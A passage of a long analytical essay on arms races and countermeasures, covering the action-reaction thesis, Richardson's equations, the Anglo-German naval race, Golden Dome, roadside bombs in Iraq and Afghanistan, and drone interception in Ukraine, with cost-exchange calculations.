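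The Korean War contains both kinds of overshoot. Chicago Boyz's *Carl von Clausewitz, On War, Book VII, Chapters 5 and 22* counts three within a year: the North Koreans in the south, MacArthur's forces in the north, and the Chinese south of Seoul. MacArthur had already saved South Korea when he pushed on towards the Chinese border. A reader of the blog suggests that he could have halted at the narrow part of the peninsula and met the Chinese from a defensive line. On that view, pushing on was a misjudgement if the goal was to protect the South. But if the goal was to occupy all of Korea, China had strong reasons to intervene wherever he paused. His successor on the ground, Matthew Ridgway, accepted a smaller goal and drove the Communist armies north in limited steps.

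Clausewitz came close to this distinction in judging Napoleon's 1812 campaign in Russia. He thought Napoleon made avoidable mistakes: he began late, wasted men in his attacks, neglected food and his line of retreat, and stayed too long in Moscow. With better planning, he might have arrived there with twice as many men. But Clausewitz denied that the campaign failed because Napoleon went too fast or too far. Russia was too big to conquer province by province, so the only hope was to shake its government by striking at Moscow, and the government did not give way. On this view, stopping at Smolensk would have saved many lives but brought Napoleon no closer to his goal.

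A better planner could still have declined to invade. Built-in overreach therefore limits a planner only to the extent that its goals are fixed, and many attackers' goals are not. Hamel (2026), in *Russia’s Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine*, argues that Russia began the 2022 invasion with ambitions too large for its forces and has since used a flexible definition of victory, under which a frozen front or limits on Ukraine's army might count as success. An attacker that lowers its goal has more places to stop, but it settles for less than it first sought because the opponent resisted.

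## Do rivals' arms programmes really answer each other?

In peacetime, rivals have years to respond to each other, whereas Napoleon's enemies had to respond while he was already marching on them. A state can even start work on a countermeasure before the other side has built the weapon. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, described the nuclear competition with the Soviet Union this way in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. In the main passage, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he said that a build-up by either country, or even a realistic prospect of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever anyone intended and whether the weapons were offensive or defensive. This is the action-reaction thesis, the claim that each rival's arms programme is mainly a response to the other's.

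George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had served on defence science panels, took up the thesis in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, a 1969 article in Scientific American that stressed uncertainty. Weapons take years to build, so each side has to prepare for what the other might have when they are finished, and a cautious planner prepares for more than is likely to appear. The rival sees the result and does the same. Rathjens thought nobody could curb the race without first reducing this uncertainty.

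McNamara had already estimated what a reaction would do, in a late-1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. The question was whether to build Nike-X, a system of radars and interceptor missiles. A light version would give 25 cities extra protection for about $10 billion, and a heavy one would do so for 50 cities at about $19 billion. The memo gives these estimates of American deaths if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976:

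| US defence | Soviets do not react | Soviets react | Missiles they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | – | – |
| Light | 15 million | 90 million | 200 |
| Heavy | 10 million | 75 million | 650 |

The heavy defence would save 90 million lives if the Soviets did not react, but only 25 million if they did. McNamara was virtually certain that they would react, and he expected the defence to cost 50 to 100 per cent more than the estimates.

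### From missile defence to multiple warheads

The best-known example of the thesis begins with the missile defence that the Soviets were building around Moscow in the 1960s, using an interceptor that NATO called Galosh. McNamara told his San Francisco audience that an enemy could beat any such system by sending more warheads, or dummy warheads, than it had interceptors (Gwertzman, 1967, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*). The United States soon had a good way to do this with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at its own target. The first American MIRVs entered service in 1970 and the first Soviet ones in 1975. On this account, the defence of one city led both countries to add thousands of warheads.

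The dates fit the \
view that MIRV was a response to Soviet missile defences, but the motives are less clear. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, telling Congress that the idea first arose because planners in 1961 and 1962 had more targets than missiles. Melvin Laird, Secretary of Defense from 1969, said that funding had begun before Washington knew about the Soviet Galosh system. Yet Krepon's *Why MIRV?* records that Foster also told a House committee in 1969 that the country had to hedge against Galosh or something better. Laird's timing does not settle the matter either, because the Americans had worried about Soviet defences before they saw any. According to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, Air Force work on penetrating such defences sped up in 1961, alongside new intelligence estimates.

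MIRVs also helped McNamara argue in Washington that missile defence was futile. Because each missile could now cover more targets, he could refuse the armed services' requests for more missiles.

In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited missile defences to a token number of interceptors. If MIRVs had only been an answer to missile defence, both sides could have given them up. The United States kept them, and the Soviets deployed theirs three years later. Daniel Buchonnet of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory opens *MIRV* (1976), a classified history, by asking why the Soviets would pay for MIRVs when they had no extensive American defence to beat. They may have been reacting to the American MIRVs. According to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, Buchonnet thought these had probably contributed to the arms race, to the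 extent that the Soviets saw them as preparation for a first strike. But the Soviets also had their own reason to want MIRVs, because their large missiles could carry many warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) credits MIRVs with helping the Soviets overtake the American land-based force.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and a Quaker, put the action-reaction idea into mathematics between the world wars. His model has two equations:

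dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The fatigue terms a and b measure how much the burden of each country's existing arms slows its arming. The grievance terms g and h are pressures to arm that would exist even if the other country had no weapons. If k and l were both zero, each country would be arming for reasons of its own, and the action-reaction thesis would be false.

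With all these terms positive, the race settles down if ab is greater than kl, in other words if fatigue outweighs reaction. The final levels are then

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

Take k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. Then ab is 1, kl is 0.25, and each country ends up with 15/0.75 = 20 units. Now raise k and l to 1.5 and leave the rest alone. Since kl is now 2.25, the race never settles. If both countries start with nothing, each has the following amounts:

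| Time | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12.6 | 34.4 |
| 4 years | 17.3 | 127.8 |
| 10 years | 19.9 | 2,948 |

In this model, a stronger reaction by the rival leaves a smaller lead but never removes it entirely. If the first country's grievance doubles to 20 in the stable race, it ends with 33.3 units and its rival with 26.7, a lead of 6.7. Had the rival stayed at 20 units, the first country would have stopped at 30 and led by 10. The reaction removed a third of the lead, and both countries paid for more arms. In the runaway race, the same change produces a lead that settles at 4 units, while both countries' totals grow without limit.

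The governments in Richardson's model are very simple, however. They have only one kind of weapon, so they cannot answer a battleship with a submarine, and they respond automatically, without looking ahead.

### Was the United States racing?

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the action-reaction thesis in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, calling it a "portentous tautology". *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints a fuller version from 1976. Wohlstetter disputed the belief that American officials kept exaggerating the Soviet threat and then built too much to meet it. He collected the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that Secretaries of Defense gave Congress between 1962 and 1972, and compared them with what the Soviets actually deployed.

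Most of the 51 forecasts gave a range. The middle of the range was too high in only two, and the top reached the true figure in only nine. When Wohlstetter excluded land-based missile silos already finished or under construction, the forecasts averaged about a third of the number the Soviets later added, and they grew worse over time. He thought the underestimates came partly from embarrassment over the "missile gap" of around 1960, when officials had predicted far more Soviet intercontinental missiles than appeared.

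He also showed that annual spending on American strategic forces had fallen by about three quarters, from $32.6 billion in the 1952 fiscal year to $7.7 billion in 1976, both in 1976 dollars, and argued that a country making such cuts was not in an arms race.

A critical reply in The New York Review of Books maintained that officials had usually overestimated the danger, and that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded their worst case. That is wrong for the forecasts Wohlstetter collected, since the top of the range was too low in 42 of the 51. But these forecasts all concern the same few Soviet programmes in the same decade, so they are not independent tests. A sample that started with the missile gap would give a less lopsided result.

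Officials could also underestimate the Soviets and still plan for the worst. In the 1966 memo, McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets were deploying missiles faster than the previous year's forecast, but no faster than the "higher than expected" case on which he had based the American programme. Wohlstetter's comparison therefore does not rule out fear as an influence on what the United States built.

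The spending figures can also fail to show a reaction, because a government can react by replacing one weapon with another and spend less. By Wohlstetter's own count, the number of American offensive strategic warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, though the average warhead became much less powerful.

Still, he seriously weakened the idea that the Soviets were only following the Americans. At first they may have been. *The Origin of MIRV* puts the American advantage in strategic missiles and bombers at ten to one in the early 1960s, which gave Moscow an obvious reason to build. But the Soviets went on building after they had caught up in land-based missiles and the United States had stopped adding launchers. Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under President Carter, observed that they built up whether the Americans did or not. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021),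 a think tank that favours missile defence, makes a related objection to critics of American programmes, who often argue that other countries will hold back if the United States does.

Some of the pressure to build came from inside each government. In December 1962, McNamara advised President Kennedy to calculate how many strategic weapons the country needed and buy twice that number. By 1967, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted missile defence and Congress had voted money to prepare for it. In the San Francisco speech that year, McNamara warned of action and reaction but also announced a $5 billion missile defence, officially against China. Senator William Fulbright predicted that this thin system would soon become a thick one, but the 1972 treaty prevented that. The United States completed a single site, in North Dakota, and shut it in 1976.

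The Soviet leaders did not share McNamara's theory either. When he explained it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in June 1967, Kosygin apparently replied that building a defence was not provocative. A government that thinks this way may defend its capital without meaning to respond to a rival's arms programme.

### Evidence from military budgets

Economists have tried to settle the question with statistics, usually by estimating Richardson's terms from two rivals' yearly military spending. If a country tends to spend more after its rival does, even after controlling for its own past spending, the reaction term should be positive.

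Studies of whether rivals arm in response to each other have had disappointing results. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, report that even for the Cold War the evidence is ambiguous and depends heavily on how researchers specify the equations. They name India and Pakistan as one of the few pairs for which researchers have found consistent evidence of a Richardson race. In 1994, however, Ido Oren found that this apparent race disappeared when he accounted for the level of hostility between the two countries. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) supports a long-run link between the two budgets, but one in which the adjustment depends on the direction in which spending has departed from the long-run relationship.

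Greece and Turkey are both in NATO and have been hostile for decades, so they look like an ideal case. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, tested whether the two military budgets were cointegrated, meaning that each may wander over the years but the two do not drift apart indefinitely. They found some cointegration, but not the kind Richardson's model predicts. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, replaced Richardson's equations with a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or a low share of military spending. The game allows for sudden changes of policy, which a smooth equation would miss.

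Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith also studied 136 countries between 1988 and 2003, mainly by comparing each country with itself over time. When a country's rivals spent more on their militaries, its own military spending hardly changed, and the small effect could have been due to chance. But its spending rose clearly with the total for all the states that affect its security, friendly or not. This second result excludes most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Governments may be responding more to how dangerous their region is than to a particular enemy. Alternatively, a war or an oil boom may raise military budgets across a region at once, without any government reacting to another.

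These studies are evidence against the idea that rivals match each other's spending, but they show little about whether rivals counter each other's weapons. An army that cancels an order for tanks and spends the same money on anti-tank missiles has reacted to its enemy without changing its budget.

### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany's naval challenge to Britain is a clearer case of reaction, though Britain, the side that reacted, was already ahead. Under laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany began to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, did not expect to match the Royal Navy soon. He wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would lose too many ships defeating it and would then be too weak to face France or Russia. He expected Britain to come to terms rather than take that risk.

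Britain instead settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which removed the third parties Tirpitz was counting on. It also launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship that outclassed all earlier ones, including Britain's own. Germany copied the type and in 1908 moved to four large ships a year. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany might have 17 by the spring of 1912, and Britain ended up ordering eight at once. Germany turned out to have about half as many as ministers had feared, so in this case exaggeration did drive a build-up.

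In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany had planned, and would build two more for each one Germany added. By then Germany was shifting money towards the army, which faced France and Russia on land. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, by a common count.

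British governments found it easier to raise taxes than the German government did, and they had no large army to maintain. In Richardson's terms, Germany had the higher fatigue. Neither side had a technical advantage for long, since Germany was building dreadnoughts within about a year of Britain's first, but Britain kept its overall lead. Sir Edward Grey, then Britain's Foreign Secretary, later wrote that the growth of armaments in Europe had made the war inevitable. If he was right, the growth of armies probably contributed more than the growth of navies, because the naval race had eased two years before the war.

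### When a reaction is worth the money

Britain reacted so strongly because it imported much of its food and could not risk losing control of the sea. McNamara believed the Soviet Union was equally unwilling to risk losing its ability to retaliate after an American attack. Rivals seem most likely to react to a programme that threatens something they cannot do without and that they can detect early. Battleships and missile-defence radars take years to build and are hard to hide.

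A state that already has enough weapons may let its rival overtake it. The United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles while the Soviets overtook it in land-based launchers. In the San Francisco speech excerpted as *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy half of Soviet industry. By this reckoning, matching each new Soviet silo would have gained the United States little, though Wohlstetter saw the failure to keep up as complacency.

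Cost also matters. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, set three conditions for deploying the defences Reagan hoped to build under the Strategic Defense Initiative. They had to work, survive an attack, and be "cost-effective at the margin". As Arms Control Wonk (2010) explains, the last condition compares the cost of adding more defence with the cost of adding enough offence to overcome it. If stopping one more warhead costs $30 million and adding one costs $10 million, the attacker has every reason to cancel the defence for a third of the price. If the prices are reversed, the attacker might do better to give up. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces a private note from the same month, in which a State Department official recorded Moscow's threat that it would have to build up its missiles instead of reducing them if the initiative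 went ahead.

McNamara's memo contains an early calculation of this sort. It shows that the answer depends on how much damage the Soviets thought they needed to be able to do. The cost-exchange ratio here is American spending on the defence divided by Soviet spending to offset it:

| American deaths the Soviets think enough to deter | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|
| 22 million | 4 |
| 33 million | 2 |
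| 44 million | 1 |
| 55 million | 0.8 |
| 66 million | 0.6 |

A Soviet government content with 22 million could cancel the defence for a quarter of its price, but one that insisted on 66 million would have had to outspend the Americans. Nitze's test also leaves out how much each side can afford. Time's *The ABM* put the Soviet economy at about half the size of the American one, so at a ratio of 2 the two countries would have borne the same burden in proportion to their incomes. A much richer country can fail the test and still stay ahead for a while, as long as it is willing to keep paying. (Armies face the same arithmetic in battle when they fire expensive missiles at cheap drones.)

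### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a shield against missile attack by any enemy, including Russia and China. The United States had previously aimed its homeland defences mainly at small attacks by countries such as North Korea, and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. The plan, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles as they climb. In May 2025 Trump said the whole system would cost $175 billion.

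Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are out of position to stop a given missile. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a constellation able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Even at the low end, a constellation that could stop two would cost about $80 billion per missile. Stopping four launched from the same area at the same moment would require roughly twice as many interceptors. An intercontinental missile costs far less than $80 billion, so against Russia or China this part of the plan fails Nitze's test by a wide margin. Cheaper rockets and satellites would narrow the gap, but their costs would have to fall enormously to close it. The interceptors on the ground have different costs.

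Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. That October Russia announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, and a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, both of which would avoid defences designed against ballistic missiles. China showed new intercontinental missiles at a parade in September. In December the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 warheads and was on course for more than 1,000 by 2030.

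Little of this can be a reaction to Golden Dome itself. President Putin unveiled both Russian weapons in 2018 and described them as an answer to America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. Analysts found China's new missile silos in satellite photographs in 2021. Both countries may have been preparing for a defence like Golden Dome long before anyone ordered it, which would fit McNamara's remark that even potential actions bring reactions. But a thesis that counts weapons built before the defence as reactions to it is hard to refute, which is close to what Wohlstetter meant by a tautology. China could also want more warheads for status, or to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan.

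A Russian build-up that began after January 2025 and went beyond Russia's earlier plans would be better evidence. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, so Russia is now free to load extra warheads onto missiles it already owns. That would probably be its cheapest response to Golden Dome, and Russia has the option because neither side gave up its MIRVs after 1972.

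## How do cheap countermeasures defeat expensive ones?

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan fared badly on Nitze's test, which compares the cost of adding a defence with the cost of beating it. Their opponents used improvised explosive devices (IEDs), homemade bombs that they usually hid in or beside roads. Most cost a few hundred dollars or less. *How the IED Won* (Shell 2017), by a US Navy bomb-disposal officer who served in both wars, attributes more than 3,500 American deaths to IEDs, about 60 per cent of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan.

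The Pentagon's effort against these bombs began in 2003 with an Army task force of 12 people. In 2006 it became the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), and by 2011 Congress had authorised nearly $21 billion for it, according to an investigation that year by the Center for Public Integrity. JIEDDO did not expect to eliminate the bombs but hoped to make them so costly and risky that insurgents would turn to something else, which they never did.

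### Measure and countermeasure

Insurgents set off many of the early bombs by radio, so the Americans fitted vehicles with jammers to block the signal. The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* describes how bombers evaded the first widely used jammer by changing frequency and soon found a way around its more advanced successor. By November 2008, JIEDDO had spent over $2.3 billion on jamming and fielded more than 37,000 jammers, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008). That is about $62,000 per jammer, including development and upkeep, to defeat triggers made from cheap consumer electronics.

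Jamming radio-triggered bombs cost more than switching to other triggers, partly because every American vehicle that left a base was supposed to carry a jammer, whether or not anyone attacked it. An insurgent who gave up radio triggers only had to change the bombs he hadn't yet made.

Other measures met similar responses. The Americans pushed rollers ahead of their vehicles to set off buried bombs early, and insurgents rearranged the bombs so that the blast still reached the vehicle. They answered heavier armour with bigger charges, and metal detectors with bombs that contained little metal. In 2010 JIEDDO sent ground-penetrating radar to find those. One American machine, meant to set off bombs with artificial lightning, drew a response before it had entered regular service. After it received some publicity, an insurgent website published ways to defeat it. (It also performed badly in tests,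 so JIEDDO cancelled it.)

Some measures worked for a time. CNA's *Counter-IED Analysis* describes how Ed Michlovich, an analyst at the research organisation, tested a secret tactic that commanders were thinking of cancelling. He took four months of records of when bombs had exploded, removed the periods when the tactic was in use, and had a computer fill the gaps 1,000 times with samples from the rest. The simulated periods consistently had more explosions than the real ones, so the tactic seemed to be preventing some. The comparison would be misleading if commanders had used the tactic mainly at quiet times, but they found it convincing and tripled their use of the tactic.

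### The *Insurgent Learning* study

The fullest evidence on whether such gains lasted comes from Afghanistan. In *Insurgent Learning*, Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2018) used newly declassified American military records of 94,679 events between January 2006 and November 2014. A bomb exploded in 36,681 of them, troops neutralised one in 43,420, and the remaining 14,578 were discoveries of stored bombs or bomb materials.

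Trebbi and colleagues measured effectiveness by whether each bomb exploded or troops cleared it and, if it exploded, whether it killed or wounded anyone. They compared bombs from the same part of the country and the same time of year, because bombs did less harm in winter, when many experienced fighters had left for Pakistan.

Neither measure improved for the Coalition, the American-led foreign forces, although it had far better armour and detection equipment in 2014 than in 2006. One statistical model showed no clear trend in the chance of an explosion, and another showed a small rise, equivalent to going from 37 per cent in 2006 to 40 per cent in 2014. The estimated chance that an exploding bomb would cause a Coalition casualty rose from 30 per cent to 32.5 per cent, but random variation could easily explain that increase.

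Afghan police, and Afghan army units that fought without Coalition support, received few of these improvements, and bombs became significantly more dangerous to them over the same years. This suggests that the Coalition would have done worse without its new equipment, though Afghan units also fought in different places and took over more of the dangerous work.

The flat casualty rate is therefore weak evidence against the Coalition having an overall lead. The *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* reports that, averaged over districts and weeks, 30 per cent of explosions against Coalition forces caused casualties, compared with 55 per cent of those against Afghan forces. Afghan forces generally travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, so armour probably explains part of the difference. Insurgents may have found a way round each new measure while the Coalition stayed better protected than Afghan forces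 throughout.

Trebbi and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the learning and do not observe it. They spent more than two years trying to get data on the countermeasures declassified, but learned that the data were too sensitive to release. They reason that because the equipment improved and the results did not, the bombs or the tactics must have improved too. They accept that the equipment might have been poor value, but think it unlikely to have been useless from the start. Canadian troops in Afghanistan, for instance, had armoured vehicles that seemed to resist the usual bombs until the Taliban made larger ones. However, the reinforcements who arrived around 2010 patrolled more on foot, without the protection of a vehicle's armour, and this could have kept casualty rates up even if the insurgents had learned nothing.

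An earlier version by Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2017) includes a simple model of such a contest. If A is the insurgents' attacking capability and D the government's defensive capability, the insurgents succeed with probability

A/(A + D).

Each side can invest in its own capability, and it also learns from what the other side has already fielded. A government that spends heavily therefore gives the insurgents more to learn from. In a version with two periods, the insurgents' success rate stays constant only if

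ρ/γ = (G/I)²

Here ρ is how much the government learns from each unit of insurgent capability, γ is how much the insurgents learn from each unit of government capability, and G and I are the two sides' total resources. If the government has ten times the insurgents' resources, it must learn 100 times as much per unit as they do for the success rate to stay flat. The insurgents would then succeed 1 time in 11, or about 9 per cent. About 39 per cent of the recorded bombs exploded, so the insurgents evidently got far more capability per dollar than the Americans did, a difference the model leaves out.

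The United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on research and development against the bombs, and from 2007 it allocated another $50 billion to bomb-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. To estimate the effect, Trebbi and colleagues assumed that without this spending, Coalition casualty rates would have risen as fast as those of the Afghan police. On that assumption, the spending prevented 849 attacks from causing casualties. They put the cost at $80 billion or more, which is about $94 million for each of those attacks. Valuing a soldier's life at $10 million, they calculated that each dollar saved 10 to 15 cents' worth of lives.

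They call these figures conjectures, and the errors run in both directions. The calculation gives equal weight to wounded and dead soldiers, which makes the return look too high. It also seems to include money spent protecting troops in Iraq without counting anyone saved there, and it leaves out the benefit of protection the Coalition already had in 2006.

### Why Iraq went differently

In Iraq, the number of attacks needed to cause one casualty rose from 5 to 20, according to Shell. In Afghanistan it fell from 14 to 11 by 2010. Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, then the director of JIEDDO, gave figures even more favourable to his organisation. He told Congress that each bomb had caused more than one Coalition casualty in June 2003, but that by 2008 insurgents had to plant more than nine to cause one (Metz, 2008).

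*House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) reports that congressional investigators doubted that a drop in casualties per attack measured success. Better surveillance and more tips from local people could also have lowered the rate, they pointed out, and insurgents were still able to plant more bombs. If insurgents made 100 attacks a month when it took 5 to cause a casualty, and 400 when it took 20, they would cause 20 casualties a month in both cases. But 400 attacks at the old rate would have caused 80, so the protection could be valuable even if casualties never fell.

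The figures on finding bombs are less consistent. According to Shell, the share of bombs that troops found and cleared rose from 40 per cent early in both wars to 60 per cent by the end of 2011. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the share stayed near 50 per cent until late 2010 and only then passed 60. It also reported that the share of bombs causing casualties in Afghanistan had twice fallen to 17 or 18 per cent and risen back to 25 within months.

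American technology suited Iraq better than Afghanistan. Many bombs in Iraq relied on radio signals, and Metz said in 2009 that jammers had driven insurgents away from radio triggers. In Afghanistan, many bombs gave off no signal to jam. Rough terrain also limited where the heaviest vehicles could go, and troops patrolling on foot went without them. The Americans had less evidence to work with in Afghanistan too, because insurgents there began using bombs heavily much later. In Iraq, Metz told a 2009 hearing, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Defeating the Improvised Explosive Device (IED) and Other Asymmetric Threats* (2010), insurgents had at times planted 2,500 bombs a month. Troops found about half of them, which gave analysts a great many fingerprints and other traces.

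The Americans used this evidence to find the people who financed, built and planted the bombs. During 18 months in Iraq, operations that JIEDDO supported killed or captured 691 people it classed as high-value terrorists. The United States was also sending more troops at the time, and Sunni tribesmen who had fought the Americans or stayed out of the war were joining them against the insurgents, a change known as the Awakening. Bomb attacks began to fall steeply in June 2007. Shell finds it hard to separate the effects of the raids, the reinforcements and the new alliances, but thinks the changed relationship with local people made the greatest difference.

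Some of the later decline reflected the American withdrawal. Attacks in Iraq fell from almost 2,000 a month in 2007 to about 500 in 2010, while the number of foreign troops dropped from 182,000 to under 50,000, so attacks per soldier hardly changed. But Shell notes that casualties fell sharply before the troops left, so withdrawal can't explain all the improvement.

A technical countermeasure such as a jammer leaves the bomb-maker free to work on a response, whereas a successful raid removes him and an alliance with his neighbours makes him harder to replace. Raids and alliances therefore reduce the number of opponents who can adapt. The Coalition achieved no comparable change in Afghanistan. Its own losses fell after Afghan forces took the lead in 2012, but bomb attacks on those forces rose by 124 per cent that year.

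### Saving lives and losing on cost

Shell compares a $265 bomb with the $525,000 armoured vehicle it can disable, which gives a cost-exchange ratio of about 1,980. This exaggerates the insurgents' advantage, since most bombs fail and mechanics can repair some vehicles. But even if it took 20 bombs to destroy each vehicle, they would cost $5,300 and the ratio would still be about 99.

Protection can lose this badly on cost and still be well worth buying. Suppose, for illustration, that an army buys 100 of these vehicles for $52.5 million, and that they raise the number of attacks per casualty from 5 to 20:

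| Situation | Attacks | Casualties | Cost of the bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old vehicles | 1,000 | 200 | $265,000 |
| New vehicles | 1,000 | 50 | $265,000 |
| New vehicles, insurgents respond | 4,000 | 200 | $1,060,000 |

If the insurgents do not respond, the army spends $350,000 for each of the 150 casualties it avoids, which most governments would consider a bargain. But the insurgents can bring casualties back to 200 by spending another $795,000 on bombs, or $1 for every $66 the army spent.

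To plant four times as many bombs, the insurgents would also need enough people, and each trip risks capture or death. In Iraq, the number of bombs rose from about 1,500 a month when JIEDDO began to 2,500 by late 2006, much less than a fourfold increase. Money was probably not the insurgents' scarcest resource, so comparing prices makes their position look better than it was.

In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) estimated that replacing infantry units' light vehicles with moderately armoured ones cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. Their preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, the figure they took as good value. The same change saved no lives in administrative and support units. Replacing the moderately armoured vehicles with the heaviest kind did not appreciably reduce deaths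 further.

The Pentagon disputed the finding about the heaviest vehicles, which include MRAPs. In USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*, former Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that MRAPs had saved thousands of lives and limbs. Gates was thinking of soldiers who survived an explosion because of the vehicle around them. Rohlfs and Sullivan, replying to a critic, stressed that they had measured a unit's total casualties, not its casualties per attack. Both sides could be partly right, because a vehicle could save the people inside it while the unit's total stayed the same, if insurgents attacked more often or with bigger bombs, or if the unit took more risks.

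### Drones and interceptors

Aircraft that can shoot down bombers and cruise missiles are an expensive defence against cheap drones. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO jets, including Dutch F-35s, shot down up to four of them. Many of the drones seem to have been Gerberas, simple decoys usually priced at about $10,000. A Sidewinder, one of the missiles such jets carry, costs more than $400,000. NATO could easily afford to fire a few, but three nights earlier Russia had launched about 810 drones at Ukraine, and firing one Sidewinder at each would have cost over $320 million.

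The United States and its allies faced this problem on a larger scale in the 2026 fighting with Iran. Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that they used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days, and that the Pentagon then sought Ukrainian interceptor drones costing about $1,000 each. Some of the missiles would have been fired at Iran's ballistic missiles, which a small interceptor drone cannot catch, so the total is a poor measure of the cost of fighting drones alone.

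A $4 million missile is still worth firing at a $50,000 drone if the drone is about to destroy a power station. The defender's difficulty is that it may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. War on the Rocks' *Ghosts of the Road* (2025), by two US Navy officers, argues that the United States risks repeating its mistakes with roadside bombs, and recommends launchers it can reuse with cheap ammunition. Its example is a launcher called VAMPIRE, which costs $2.85 million and fires $30,000 rockets, used against Shahed drones at $50,000 each. If every rocket hits, the defender saves $20,000 per drone and recovers the price of the launcher after about 143 of them:

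| Drones shot down | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.15 million | $0.5 million |
| 143 | $7.14 million | $7.15 million |
| 500 | $17.85 million | $25 million |

If only 80 per cent of the rockets hit, the defender needs 228 kills to break even, and at 60 per cent or less it never breaks even. The launcher also reaches only about four nautical miles, so an attacker can send its drones elsewhere, and a country may have to buy many launchers that rarely fire.

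Defences against small drones can be cheaper still. Both armies in Ukraine have hung netting, some of it old fishing gear, over roads and vehicles, and it can stop a $500 drone. Against the larger Shaheds, Ukraine put up barriers that blocked low approaches and made the drones easier to shoot. Russia responded by flying the drones higher and having them dive steeply at the end, which lowered Ukraine's interception rate for a time.

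Ukraine's interceptor drones have done much to restore the balance. Ukraine stopped 80.2 per cent of attacking drones and missiles in December 2025 and 90 per cent in March 2026, even as Russia launched record numbers (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). The Defence Ministry credited new systems and improvements to older ones. If every attacker had been a $50,000 drone, each one that got through would have cost Russia about $250,000 in December and $500,000 in March.

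Russia then turned increasingly to jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) traces the year's contest between these drones and the interceptors. The drones fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour and can cut the time a Ukrainian gun crew has to react from about a minute to six seconds (Katola, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, 2026). By late September Ukraine was stopping 55 per cent of them. On 30 September its Air Force reported a record 84 per cent, including drones it had jammed (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). One good result does not show that the higher rate will last, as the Americans had found in Afghanistan.

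Stopping a jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*). Only interceptor drones come near the bottom of that range. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, says Ukraine can design interceptors fast enough to catch the jets but will find it hard to mass-produce them cheaply (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*). President Zelensky says captured documents show that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Jet engines also make Russia's drones more expensive, so Ukraine can pay more for each interceptor and still come out ahead on cost.

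## What decides which side adapts faster in a war?

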